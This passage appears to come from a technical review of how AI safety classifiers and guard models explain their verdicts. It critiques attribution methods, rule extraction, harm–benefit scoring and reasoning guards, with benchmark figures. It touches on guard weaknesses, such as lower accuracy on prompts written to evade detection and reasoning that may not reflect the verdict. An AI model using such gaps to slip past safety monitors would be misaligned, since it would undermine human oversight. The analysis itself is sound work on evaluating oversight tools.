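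Attributions spread over many words can be hard to use. For one comment that the classifier correctly passed with 99.7% confidence, the words with the largest integrated gradients were "away", "war", "to" and "firms", with "http" a little further down. It's hard to see how a moderator could use that list. It might accurately describe a classifier that relies on odd words, or the attribution method might have produced the odd result.

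The study can't distinguish these possibilities, because Dhara and Sheth chose cases by hand and did not measure faithfulness. They also don't report how many of the 238 errors were of each type. Shapley values also concentrated on a few explicit words in comments that the classifier flagged correctly. Heavy reliance on one word may be a reason for a moderator to look again, but on this evidence it does not separate wrong verdicts from right ones.

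### A guardrail that labels its own words

LIME and Shapley values explain a classifier that is already built. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, instead trained a classifier to give a verdict and pick out the words that explain it. It reads only prompts. Its largest version has 304 million parameters, which is small for a guard model.

The guardrail first turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers that reflects the token's context. Two small classifiers use these lists. One takes a weighted average of them over the whole prompt and labels the prompt safe or unsafe. The other labels each token safe or unsafe, and the tokens labeled unsafe are the explanation. The classifiers share most of their computation, so whatever drives one probably influences the other. However, the first doesn't use the token labels, so the guardrail could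 flag a prompt without marking any tokens, or mark tokens in a prompt that it passes.

To train the second classifier, Islam and Surdeanu needed prompts with the unsafe words already marked, so they had GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, mark them. Language models tend to answer as if a question's premise were true, so the researchers asked about each prompt twice, once why it was safe and once why it was unsafe. They used the answers only if GPT-4o-mini gave the correct label both times, and kept only the words marked in both answers. For "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", this left "hack" and "steal personal data". The procedure produced word labels for about two thirds of the prompts in the AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix datasets and 86% of those in the ToxicChat dataset.

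The table shows how well several methods reproduced these labels on new prompts from the same dataset, measured by F1 score. All use the large version of the underlying model.

| Method | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight Explainable Guardrail | 79.6 | 75.8 | 66.0 |
| Classifier trained on word labels only | 69.5 | 70.4 | 45.5 |
| Shapley values | 45.9 | 39.9 | 21.5 |
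| LIME | 31.7 | 33.4 | 17.7 |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that explaining a classifier afterwards is less effective than training it to explain itself. The comparison doesn't really support this. The guardrail was trained on thousands of GPT-4o-mini's labels, whereas the researchers used those labels only to choose a cut-off for LIME and Shapley values. More importantly, agreement with the labels measures how plausible an explanation is, because the labels record which words GPT-4o-mini associates with harm and were made without access to how any of these classifiers work. If a classifier had flagged a prompt because of an irrelevant word, a faithful explanation would name that word and score lower for it.

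Adding a human annotator doesn't change this. One expert marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each dataset, and these choices matched GPT-4o-mini's moderately well, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.44 and 0.55. Many disagreements were about whether to mark "kill" or "kill someone". This is decent evidence that the labels make sense to a human reader, and they may help someone check whether the verdict is correct.

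Islam and Surdeanu tested the guardrail on prompts similar to the invented example. They used XSTest, a set of test prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The large guardrail wrongly flagged 1.6% of the harmless prompts when trained on WildGuardMix, but 22% when trained on AEGIS2.0. XSTest has no word labels, so they tested only the verdicts, not how well the guardrail explains its decisions on such prompts.

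### Masking the words

Islam and Surdeanu also ran a test aimed at faithfulness. They masked the words that the guardrail had most confidently labelled unsafe and classified the prompts again. If the verdict depended on those words, performance should fall.

Masking the words meant to explain a flag lowered the middle-sized guardrail's F1 score much more on AEGIS2.0 than on WildGuardMix. On AEGIS2.0 the score fell from 86.5 to 66.7 with one word masked, 52.0 with two and 40.4 with three. On WildGuardMix it fell from 87.1 to 83.3, 80.5 and 77.0. An F1 score of 77.0 requires recall of at least about 63%, so the guardrail still flagged most of the harmful WildGuardMix prompts with three words masked.

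A small drop in the score after masking doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. If a text names two weapons, and either would be enough for a score of 0.9, masking one changes nothing because the other is still there, even though both are part of the cause. Harmful WildGuardMix prompts may contain evidence in more than three words. Even so, a user who was told that these three words caused the flag would probably expect it to disappear without them.

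A large drop is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the score falls when random words are masked, which Islam and Surdeanu don't report. If masking three random words had cut the AEGIS2.0 score from 86.5 to 80, the explanation would look very informative, but if it had cut the score to 45, the explanation would have added almost nothing. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) includes this comparison in its definition of the test, because some explanations do no better than choosing tokens at random. Islam and Surdeanu also didn't mask the words chosen by LIME or Shapley values, so there is no evidence that the guardrail's explanations are more faithful than the ones those methods produce.

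Masking random words is only a minimal control. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, compares masking the top-ranked token with masking 20 randomly drawn ones, leaving out punctuation and formatting. It acknowledges that the random tokens match the top one only in number and in how they are masked. For a harm classifier, many random words would be ones like "the" or "how". A harder test would mask verbs and nouns that are not in the explanation but sound as alarming as the words that are.

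Masking also changes what the text means. With "hack" and "steal personal data" gone, the example prompt asks how to do something unspecified to an account. Calling that harmless is arguably correct, but the test counts it as an error because the prompt is still labeled unsafe. A classifier that understood the whole request would show the same drop as one that reacted to a list of keywords. *DMDIntel* (2026) finds a related problem with hate speech. Masking the words picked by integrated gradients reduced accuracy substantially, but the method often picked a narrow set of toxic keywords and missed other words that mattered in context.

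The masked text may also be unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that an image classifier's score might drop simply because the altered picture is unnatural. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that a version of Google's Gemma model often treated text as abnormal after the researchers had masked or erased important tokens. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) adds that masking important words one after another can strongly resemble an adversarial attack, in which someone alters a text to fool a classifier, so a big drop in the score could mean that the classifier is fragile.

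Researchers have two main ways to reduce the problem. The 2024 study has another model replace the important words with natural ones, so the text still reads normally. The 2023 study on masked language models masks tokens in half of the training examples, so the classifier learns to handle gaps. The second approach makes the test more reliable, but it requires training the classifier differently, so it can't be used to check the explanations of a classifier already in service.

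Earlier tests changed the model instead of the input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, or trained them on shuffled labels, and checked whether the explanations changed. Plain gradients changed, as they should. A popular variant called guided backpropagation barely changed when the weights were random, so its pictures could not have been explaining what the model had learned. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, since the numbers changed but the outline of the object stayed visible. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the outcome depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the test. An explanation that passes can still misdescribe the model, because the test only checks whether the explanation depends on it.

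### Limits proved for attribution

Better testing can't remove every difficulty. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on how well anyone can use an attribution to predict the model's response to a change in the input.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. A complete method assigns each feature a share of the score, and the shares add up to the difference between the score and the average score on a baseline. If a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the share it would have got from its own function alone.

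Suppose that someone wants to know whether increasing a feature slightly would raise or lower the score, and has a rule for deciding from the attribution. Let specificity be the rule's chance of being right about a model whose score rises, taking the worst such model, and let sensitivity be the same for models whose score falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any rule

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

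Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the attribution alone has a better guarantee than a coin toss. The same holds for other pairs of possibilities, such as the model being sensitive to the feature or ignoring it.

The proof relies on the distance between the input and the baseline. With a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness forces the feature's attribution to equal the total rise in the score. One model's score might rise from 0 to 0.8 by the halfway point and then stay flat. Another's might rise to 1 and then fall, passing 0.8 at the input and continuing to fall beyond it. The attribution is 0.8 in both cases, although a small increase in the feature does nothing in the first model and lowers the score in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues show that in a rich enough class of models, changing a model's behaviour far from the input can always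 give the attribution any value, even if its behaviour near the input stays the same.

This worst-case result does not show that attributions are useless for any particular harm classifier, because real classifiers might not have the awkward shapes used in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained small neural networks on five tables of data and three sets of images. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behavior near the input, did much better on some of the tables but not on the images. They ran no experiments on text.

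The theorem also assumes features that can vary smoothly, or at least take more than a few values. It doesn't cover words that are either present or absent, but such a word can also have a Shapley value of zero and still change the verdict. Suppose an output scores 0.1 with neither "kill" nor "process", 0.7 with "kill" alone, and 0.4 with "process", whether or not "kill" is also present. The Shapley value of "process" is then zero, yet deleting it from an output that contains both words raises the score from 0.4 to 0.7 and turns a pass into a flag.

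Correlated features cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Roughly, if two features carry much the same information, equally good models can rely on either one. Words associated with a dangerous topic tend to appear together, so a company that retrains its classifier might find that different words rank highest even though hardly any verdicts have changed.

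### Questions that attribution can still answer

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model for it directly. A plain gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change. For larger changes, one can run the model on many altered inputs. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features, provided its score can't change too abruptly. Islam and Surdeanu's middle-sized guardrail takes about 8 milliseconds per prompt, so it would finish that many runs in under three minutes.

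The direct way to check whether a classifier would still flag a text without the word "kill" is to remove the word and look at the new score, which may take only one extra run. Integrated gradients may be a poor substitute. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) looked for the passages in a conversation whose deletion changes a model's unsafe response. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, integrated gradients scored 53, while the study's own method scored 94. The study explains that gradients measure sensitivity to tiny changes, whereas deleting a passage is a large change. It tested models that write answers, not classifiers, but this explanation would apply to both.

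Attribution seems most useful for deciding what to test. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME gave high weight to the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either topic. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. LIME's estimate of the word's share of the score didn't have to be exact to be helpful, because the researchers could check by counting posts whether the word was linked to atheism.

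Direct tests are more complicated when a classifier reads the prompt and the output together. Deleting every suspicious word from the output might still leave the score above the threshold because of what the user asked. In that case, no single word in the output was necessary for the flag.

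## Explaining a verdict by concepts and rules

A list of influential words leaves the reader to guess what connects them. Some explanations are meant to show the connection through concepts, which are named properties broader than a word, such as "gives instructions for a weapon". A rule then states which concepts lead to which verdict. Rules are attractive because a harm policy also consists of rules, so a person could compare the two line by line. Researchers have tried to extract rules from finished classifiers and have built new classifiers whose scores consist of named parts.

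### Extracting rules from a finished classifier

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) presents two algorithms from IBM Research. CLoVE explains one verdict at a time, and GloVE merges many of these explanations into rules for the whole classifier. The researchers tried them on two guard models, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard, mostly using prompts rather than outputs.

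Their main example is the prompt "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?", which the guard model wrongly flags. CLoVE explains the flag in three steps:

1. A separate language model, the generator, argues for each possible verdict and condenses its arguments into short concepts. For "harmful" these include "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", and for "harmless" they include "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".
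2. The attribution method LIME finds the words that favoured each verdict. "Cut off" favoured "harmful", while "fish" and "cooking" favoured "harmless".
3. Another language model, the verifier, decides whether those words support each concept. CLoVE drops the concepts that fail.

The finished explanation is that the prompt is harmful because of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, despite the culinary context and genuine inquiry. The "despite" half is a good idea because it points the operator to an exemption that the guard model isn't applying. The rules that Oesterling and colleagues fitted to annotators could not do this, since they allowed only features that count towards "unsafe".

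Gajcin and colleagues describe the verified concepts as "causally sufficient to flip the outcome", but their procedure doesn't show this. The verifier receives only a concept and a few words, so it can check only whether they are related in meaning. CLoVE never adds or removes a concept and then reruns the guard model. The only causal evidence comes from LIME and concerns words. "Cut off" may well have raised the score, but those words would also support "violence" or "butchery", and the guard model might not respond to any of these concepts as such.

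A direct test would separate the phrase from the concept. "How do I remove the heads of some fish?" is still about removing heads but doesn't use the phrase "cut off", and "How do I cut off the crusts?" uses the phrase but isn't about heads. If the classifier flags only the question about crusts, the "because" half of the explanation is wrong.

GloVE starts by linking concepts that appeared in the same explanation. It then groups similar concepts, has a language model suggest a common label for each group, and uses a program called FactReasoner to choose the label that follows from the most concepts in the group. After several rounds, it extracts rules of the form "harmful if A, despite B or C". Such a rule applies only when a text contains A and at least one of B and C. Read literally, a rule about weapons "despite a video game context" would not cover a request for a weapon that doesn't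 mention a video game.

The paper proves that merging preserves the links between concepts, and gives a lower bound on how well the merged labels cover the original ones. These guarantees relate GloVE's rules only to CLoVE's explanations, not to the guard model itself, so if CLoVE picked the wrong concepts, GloVE's rules will repeat the error.

### How much agreement with the classifier shows

Gajcin and colleagues judge the rules by fidelity, the share of texts that the rules and the guard model label the same way. They also call this faithfulness, but two systems can give the same labels for different reasons. The table compares GloVE with GELPE, an older method that fits a decision tree to influential words.

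| Dataset | Granite Guardian, GloVE | Granite Guardian, GELPE | Llama Guard, GloVE | Llama Guard, GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| OpenAI moderation | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

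GloVE's rules agreed with Llama Guard on 97% of prompts in both HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests. These are the highest figures but the least informative, because both datasets contain only harmful prompts and a good guard model flags nearly all of them. *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports F1 scores for Llama Guard 3 of 98.4 and 99.5 out of 100 on these datasets. No flag can be a false positive when every prompt is harmful, so the scores imply that Llama Guard flagged about 97% and 99% of the prompts. A single rule that labels every prompt harmful would therefore agree with Llama Guard at those same rates.

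Fidelity on such datasets mostly reflects how readily the rules flag content as harmful. When Gajcin and colleagues left out the FactReasoner check, agreement with Granite Guardian on SimpleSafetyTests fell from 99% to zero, presumably because the rules went from flagging almost everything to flagging nothing.

The datasets that mix harmful and harmless texts (BeaverTails, OpenAI moderation, SafeRLHF and XSTest) are a better test. On these, GloVE matched Granite Guardian's verdicts on 71–84% of texts and Llama Guard's on 57–73%. Even these figures need a baseline, because a method can agree with a classifier on most texts while matching almost none of its flags. On XSTest, GELPE's tree agreed with Llama Guard on 63% of texts, but its F1 score on the flags was only 0.08. GloVE's rules matched many more of the flags but agreed with Llama Guard on slightly fewer texts overall.

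Another result counts against the rules as an explanation of Granite Guardian, although the paper presents it as a strength. The researchers added unrelated material before and after 100 texts from the OpenAI dataset. Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. A faithful explanation would have made the same mistakes as Granite Guardian. If the two were about equally accurate before the change, as they were on the full dataset, they must have disagreed on roughly a third of the altered texts.

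The rules didn't clearly help people either. Gajcin and colleagues recruited 18 participants from their own organization, gave half of them explanations from GloVE and the other half explanations from GELPE, and asked each person to predict the guard model's verdicts on 10 XSTest prompts. Those who read GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and the others 58%, not a significant difference. Everyone received some explanation, so the study didn't test whether either kind was better than none. Even someone who applied the rules perfectly would match Granite Guardian on only about 74% of XSTest and Llama Guard on 60%.

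### The case for models that are readable from the start

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that nobody should rely on such explanations when the stakes are high. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates an opaque one, which is a fair description of GloVE's rules. Such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. If it is right 90% of the time, a reader can't tell whether a given case is in the other 10%.

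This seems correct about imitations, but it doesn't apply to every statement about a classifier. For example, "Deleting 'cut off' brings the score below the threshold" can be exactly true without imitating the classifier. The 10% is also less worrying than it sounds, because anyone who can run both models can find the cases where their labels differ.

Rudin's stronger objection is that a model can match another's predictions while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Similarly, the rule "harmful if it mentions a weapon" could match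 the verdicts of a guard model that responds to step-by-step instructions, if weapons and such instructions usually occur together in the test data.

Rudin's alternative is to build models simple enough to read. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin expects such models to exist more generally because a limited dataset usually allows many models of nearly equal accuracy, and a larger set of these is more likely to include a readable one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that reasonable-sounding explanations can discourage people from looking for a readable model.

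The three rules work on a table whose columns already have a meaning. Text has no such columns, so someone has to label a paragraph with a feature such as "mentions a weapon" before a rule can use it. Rudin recognizes a similar difficulty with images and recommends prototype networks, which classify a bird, for example, by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that parts such a network measures as similar may not look similar to a person. Carefully made noise, or even ordinary JPEG compression, could make the network's comparisons incoherent.

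*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) questions whether an explanation has to reproduce the model's reasoning. Doctors' explanations often don't match how they reached a diagnosis, and patients reasonably rely on them anyway. An explanation added afterwards can still help a user predict how a system will behave, decide when to overrule it, and defend the resulting decision. This is a good reply to the view that unfaithful explanations are worthless. But it requires that explanations improve what users can do, and GloVE's readers were barely better at predicting verdicts than the comparison group.

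Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, regulators could forbid an opaque model whenever a readable one performs equally well. Such a rule would affect harm classifiers only if someone can build a readable classifier that performs as well as the opaque ones.

### A score made of harms and benefits

SafetyAnalyst is one of the more serious attempts. It classifies only prompts, and uses two small language models, fine-tuned from Llama 3.1, to predict what would happen if a model gave a helpful answer. One lists the people and groups who might suffer, the actions that could harm them, and the effects of each action. The other does the same for benefits. Both rate how likely and how extensive each effect would be, and whether it would be immediate. They were trained on 18.5 million such entries that larger models had written about some 19,000 prompts.

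A separate formula then computes the harmfulness score:

H = Σ γ × W(action) × W(likelihood) × W(extent) × W(immediacy)

The sum runs over every effect on every stakeholder. Each W is a weight, and γ discounts later effects and benefits. Harms count as positive and benefits as negative. SafetyAnalyst flags the prompt if H is above zero. The formula has 28 adjustable numbers, 16 of them for categories of harmful action such as deception. Li and colleagues chose the values that best reproduced the labels of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts.

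For the prompt "Can you explain how phishing scams work?", the largest entries were these:

| Predicted effect | Contribution |
|---|---|
| People at risk of phishing suffer social harm (high likelihood) | +0.21 |
| People at risk of phishing lose money (medium likelihood) | +0.07 |
| Businesses lose money (medium likelihood) | +0.07 |
| Organizations pass the information on to customers | −0.13 |
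| Organizations improve their security training | −0.13 |
| The user gets better at spotting scams | −0.13 |

These add up to −0.04. The remaining effects bring the total to −0.05, so the prompt narrowly passes. An immediate effect with high likelihood counts in full, so the weight for deception must be about 0.21. We can also infer from the table that medium likelihood cuts a contribution to a third.

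Because the score is a plain sum, this account of the last step is guaranteed to be faithful to how the score is computed. An operator can also work out exactly what a change of policy would do. For example, raising the weight for deception from 0.21 to 0.25 would add about 0.07 to the three harms, which is enough to flag the prompt. An ordinary guard model doesn't allow a comparable calculation.

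Li and colleagues also tested which parts of the analysis affect the verdict. Shuffling the likelihood ratings between effects lowered the F1 score on one set of prompts from 90.9 to 82.0. Shuffling the extent ratings lowered it only to 90.7, and shuffling the benefits only to 89.9. So when a user reads that a harm is "substantial", that rating hardly affects the verdict.

SafetyAnalyst averaged an F1 score of 81.2 on six sets of test prompts, compared with 71.7 for WildGuard, the best of the specialized guard models tested. GPT-4, now long out of date, scored 81.6 when simply asked for a verdict. These results seem to strongly support Rudin's view that readability need not reduce accuracy.

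However, the average has the same weakness as GloVE's fidelity. Only the two WildGuardTest sets include harmless prompts, and because the average weights each set by size, sets containing only unsafe prompts make up about 90% of it. A classifier that flagged every prompt would score 100 on those sets and average at least 90, well above every system in the comparison. On WildGuardTest, where false positives lower the score, SafetyAnalyst scored 90.9 on ordinary prompts, compared with WildGuard's 91.7, and 79.6 on prompts written to evade detection, compared with 85.5. WildGuard may have had an advantage because its developers made the test, but on this evidence SafetyAnalyst, the readable model, was somewhat less accurate. It was also slower, taking about 6 seconds per prompt, compared with WildGuard's 0.2.

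### Whether a predicted effect is a feature of the text

SafetyAnalyst defines a "high" likelihood of causing social harm as a chance above 70%. Whether explaining phishing meets that threshold is a forecast about the world, so readers can't check it in the text the way they can check whether the text mentions phishing. The forecast also depends on who is asking, so the context argument applies here too. A language model makes a few hundred such forecasts before the readable sum begins, and nothing explains how it makes them.

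People who read the forecasts often disagreed with them. Li and colleagues paid annotators to rate whether the entries were plausible. Excluding "unsure" answers, annotators accepted the harmful effects that SafetyAnalyst predicted in 54% of ratings and the beneficial ones in 56%. Li and colleagues call this broad agreement, which seems an overstatement. The annotators agreed more often with the choice of stakeholders (77%) and the likelihood ratings (73%).

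In the phishing example, the entry with the most weight is an implausible prediction that people at risk of phishing will probably suffer something like rejection or a damaged reputation if a chatbot explains how the scams work. The prompt passed because more plausible benefits outweighed this doubtful harm, so the verdict was right but the reasons for it were only partly good.

Li and colleagues argue that the lists' competitive benchmark scores show that the lists broadly match the concerns of the people who labelled the benchmarks. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, give a reason to doubt this inference. They studied image classifiers called concept bottleneck models, in which an opaque network scores named concepts and a simple formula turns the scores into a label. Many recent versions learn their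 concepts from another AI model's labels instead of an expert's. Debole and colleagues found that these labels could differ considerably from the experts', and that classifiers often gave correct answers despite having learned the concepts poorly. A classifier's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its scores measure the concepts they are named after.

### Information that passes through the named parts

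Even an accurate concept score can encode information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem called leakage. Debole and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier that labels photographs of celebrities as male or female. Its score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team in the picture, which helps the classifier predict "male". A person reading the explanation would see only that youth counted towards the answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that graded scores, such as probabilities, make leakage easier than yes-or-no labels do, because the last step can use small differences in the scores.

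Leakage could happen in SafetyAnalyst because H is a sum rather than an average, so a longer list of harms produces a higher score. For harmful prompts, the model names on average 15.0 stakeholders, 3.9 harmful actions for each and 3.6 effects of each action, or roughly 210 harmful effects, compared with about 90 for harmless prompts. Dangerous requests may really affect more people, but if the model also lists more harms when a prompt merely sounds dangerous, that impression raises the score without appearing as a reason.

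The length of the lists is a problem for readers too. A harmful prompt produces around 400 effects, including benefits, while Rudin suggests that people can handle about seven items at once. A model can therefore be open to inspection but too large to understand. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) reports an experiment on public policy problems in which readable models were not necessarily easier for people to explain than opaque ones.

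In other guard systems, different parts are readable. *R^2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) starts with learned detectors that estimate the probability of categories such as self-harm in a prompt or output. The system uses these estimates to calculate the probability of every combination of categories being present or absent, then gives more weight to combinations that obey rules such as "self-harm implies unsafe". In one example this raised the probability of "unsafe" from 0.48 to 0.63. An operator can read and edit the rules, but the rules don't explain the self-harm detector's estimate. *GLiGuard* (2026) is similar in this respect. It labels the safety of the prompt and response, the category of harm and the type of attack, and fixed rules combine these labels into a verdict.

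These systems at least name the category behind a flag, but a user who wants to contest a verdict would often need to know which line of the policy the output was judged to violate. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) notes that guard models such as Llama Guard and WildGuard use a fixed list of 6 to 14 categories and don't return a verdict for each written criterion.

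The loss of accuracy from a strict bottleneck seems to vary. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reports text classifiers with accuracy within 1% of opaque ones. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) had a language model score social media posts against a list of adjectives, then trained a small hate speech classifier on the scores. The classifier beat the latest published results on four of five datasets. Adding an opaque representation of each post improved performance by a further 1.8% on average, so the adjectives apparently missed some useful information. The paper states that its method doesn't make the language model itself transparent.

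Named parts can still help someone check a verdict, as one of SafetyAnalyst's failures shows. The prompt asked for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under 12 months old, which can give them botulism. SafetyAnalyst didn't list any physical harm to the infants. A reviewer who knows about the risk can spot the omission and reject the verdict without knowing how the model works, but one who doesn't would see nothing obviously missing from the long, orderly list.

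## Guard models that write out their reasons

A paragraph of reasons is easier to read than a list of 400 predicted effects, so some guard models write a rationale for their verdicts. A good rationale points to something in the output and connects it to a rule, and a reader can check both. It is less clear whether the rationale also shows what caused the verdict, and the way developers train these guards gives some reason to doubt that it does.

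### How GuardReasoner learns to reason

GuardReasoner, released in January 2025, became the standard point of comparison for later reasoning guards. GPT-4o wrote its training rationales and was given the correct labels to work from. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, keep each step as small as possible, and make the reasoning consistent with the conclusion. The examples averaged between three and four steps.

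They then fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to minimize

−log P(R, Y | I, X, S)

averaged over the examples. Here I is the instruction, X the user's prompt, S the response, R the reasoning and Y the three labels. In words, the guard learns to make the whole text, reasoning followed by labels, as probable as possible. Nothing in the formula stops the guard from settling on a label first and then writing steps that lead up to it.

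The next stage uses direct preference optimization, a method that gives a model pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely. The guard labels each training example several times, with enough randomness that its outputs vary. If some of the labels are right and some are wrong, the example counts as hard. Liu and colleagues find more hard examples with three other guards, each trained on a different part of the data. For each hard example they take one correct and one incorrect output and minimize

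−α log σ(A − B)

A measures how much more probable the correct output has become since the start of this stage, on a logarithmic scale, and B measures the same for the incorrect output. The weight α is larger for examples the guard usually gets wrong, so an example it gets right in one of four tries counts for more than one it gets right in three of four.

"Correct" refers only to the labels. If the preferred output misdescribed the exchange but ended with the right labels, training would still make that error more likely.

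The largest GuardReasoner averaged an F1 score of 81.1 at classifying prompts, compared with 78.0 for GPT-4o reasoning step by step and 68.5 for Llama Guard 3. These figures don't show that reasoning caused its higher score, because GuardReasoner also trained on data from the same collections as several of the tests.

### Guards that read the policy

GuardReasoner learned what counts as harmful from labels, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard receives a written policy each time it runs. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens with definitions, criteria for what to flag and what to allow, and borderline examples. Each rule can have its own identifier. The guard reasons about the policy in one channel and answers in another, in the format the operator requests. The answer can be a single digit or include the rules that apply and a short rationale. In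 the guide's sample answer, the content breaks rule H2.f because it compares a protected class to animals.

Of the designs discussed so far, this one comes closest to what someone contesting a verdict needs. They can look up H2.f, search the text for the comparison, and reject the flag if either is missing. This check works even if the citation is unfaithful, but it doesn't show whether the guard followed the rule or merely conformed to it.

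In the sample answer, the verdict comes first and the rationale last. The guide tells operators to ask the model to "decide, then justify briefly". A language model writes from left to right, so a rationale that follows the verdict can't have influenced it. The longer reasoning in the other channel might have influenced the verdict, but the short rationale may not summarize that reasoning accurately.

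OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says developers can review the longer reasoning to understand how the model reaches its decisions. But the technical report from the same day, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to interpret. An operator who sees a rule in the reasoning should therefore check that the policy contains it. OpenAI also reports that it put no direct training pressure on the reasoning. That avoids one way of making the reasoning look better than it is, but it doesn't make the reasoning faithful.

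In OpenAI's internal test, a model had to apply several policies at once and get every label right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did so on 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from. These scores look low partly because a single wrong label fails the whole text. With five policies, for example, a guard that labelled each one correctly 86% of the time, independently, would score about 47%. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can perform better, so an operator may have to give up some accuracy to get citations.

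### Rationales that contradict the verdict

If a rationale and a verdict conflict, the rationale doesn't explain the verdict. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, describe guards that identify a harm in their reasoning and then label the text safe, and guards that call a text harmless in their reasoning and then flag it. They score each rationale on whether it applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from the rationale.

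Wang and colleagues had another model write rationales, discarded those with low scores, and trained a guard on the rest. They also added a training term meant to keep the guard's internal components for reasoning and for deciding as closely linked as they are in consistent examples. Both kinds of conflict became less common. Accuracy improved only slightly, with an average F1 score of 81.6 on prompts, compared with 80.8 for the largest GuardReasoner.

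Consistency between a rationale and its verdict is desirable, but it is weak evidence that the rationale is faithful, because a rationale written to fit a verdict will also be consistent with it. The model that wrote ConsisGuard's training rationales was given the correct verdicts, as was GPT-4o when it wrote GuardReasoner's.

### Guards that do without reasoning

If reasoning improves verdicts, a guard trained without it should do worse. Na (2026) tested this in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B in two ways on GuardReasoner's training data. One version learned to write the reasoning and then the labels, and the other learned to write only the labels. Both used the same 127,465 examples and training schedule, with three runs of each.

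The average F1 score across prompt harm, response harm and refusals was almost the same with reasoning (81.35) as without it (81.42). In an older model, T5-base, reasoning lowered the score from 80.02 to 72.97, but Na puts less weight on this result because it may reflect a known weakness in how such models generate text.

Na's own guard, LeanGuard, generates no text. It is an encoder, a model that reads the whole exchange at once and turns it into one list of numbers. Three linear classifiers use this list to label the prompt, label the response and decide whether the response is a refusal. LeanGuard has 395 million parameters and scored 82.90, against 82.05 for the smallest GuardReasoner and 82.50 for the 3-billion-parameter version, while using roughly a hundredth of the computation. The encoder is also a newer model than Llama, so Na concludes only that a small classifier is good enough.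 The evidence about reasoning comes from the two versions of Llama.

Na also argues that reasoning guards are no more robust. LeanGuard still scored 80.56 with 30% of its training labels corrupted, but Na didn't train a reasoning guard on corrupted labels for comparison. A test with a strict threshold is more informative. When each guard's threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless texts, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guard only 10.1%. The reasoning guard's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. They probably cluster because the reasoning has usually stated a conclusion before the guard produces a score.

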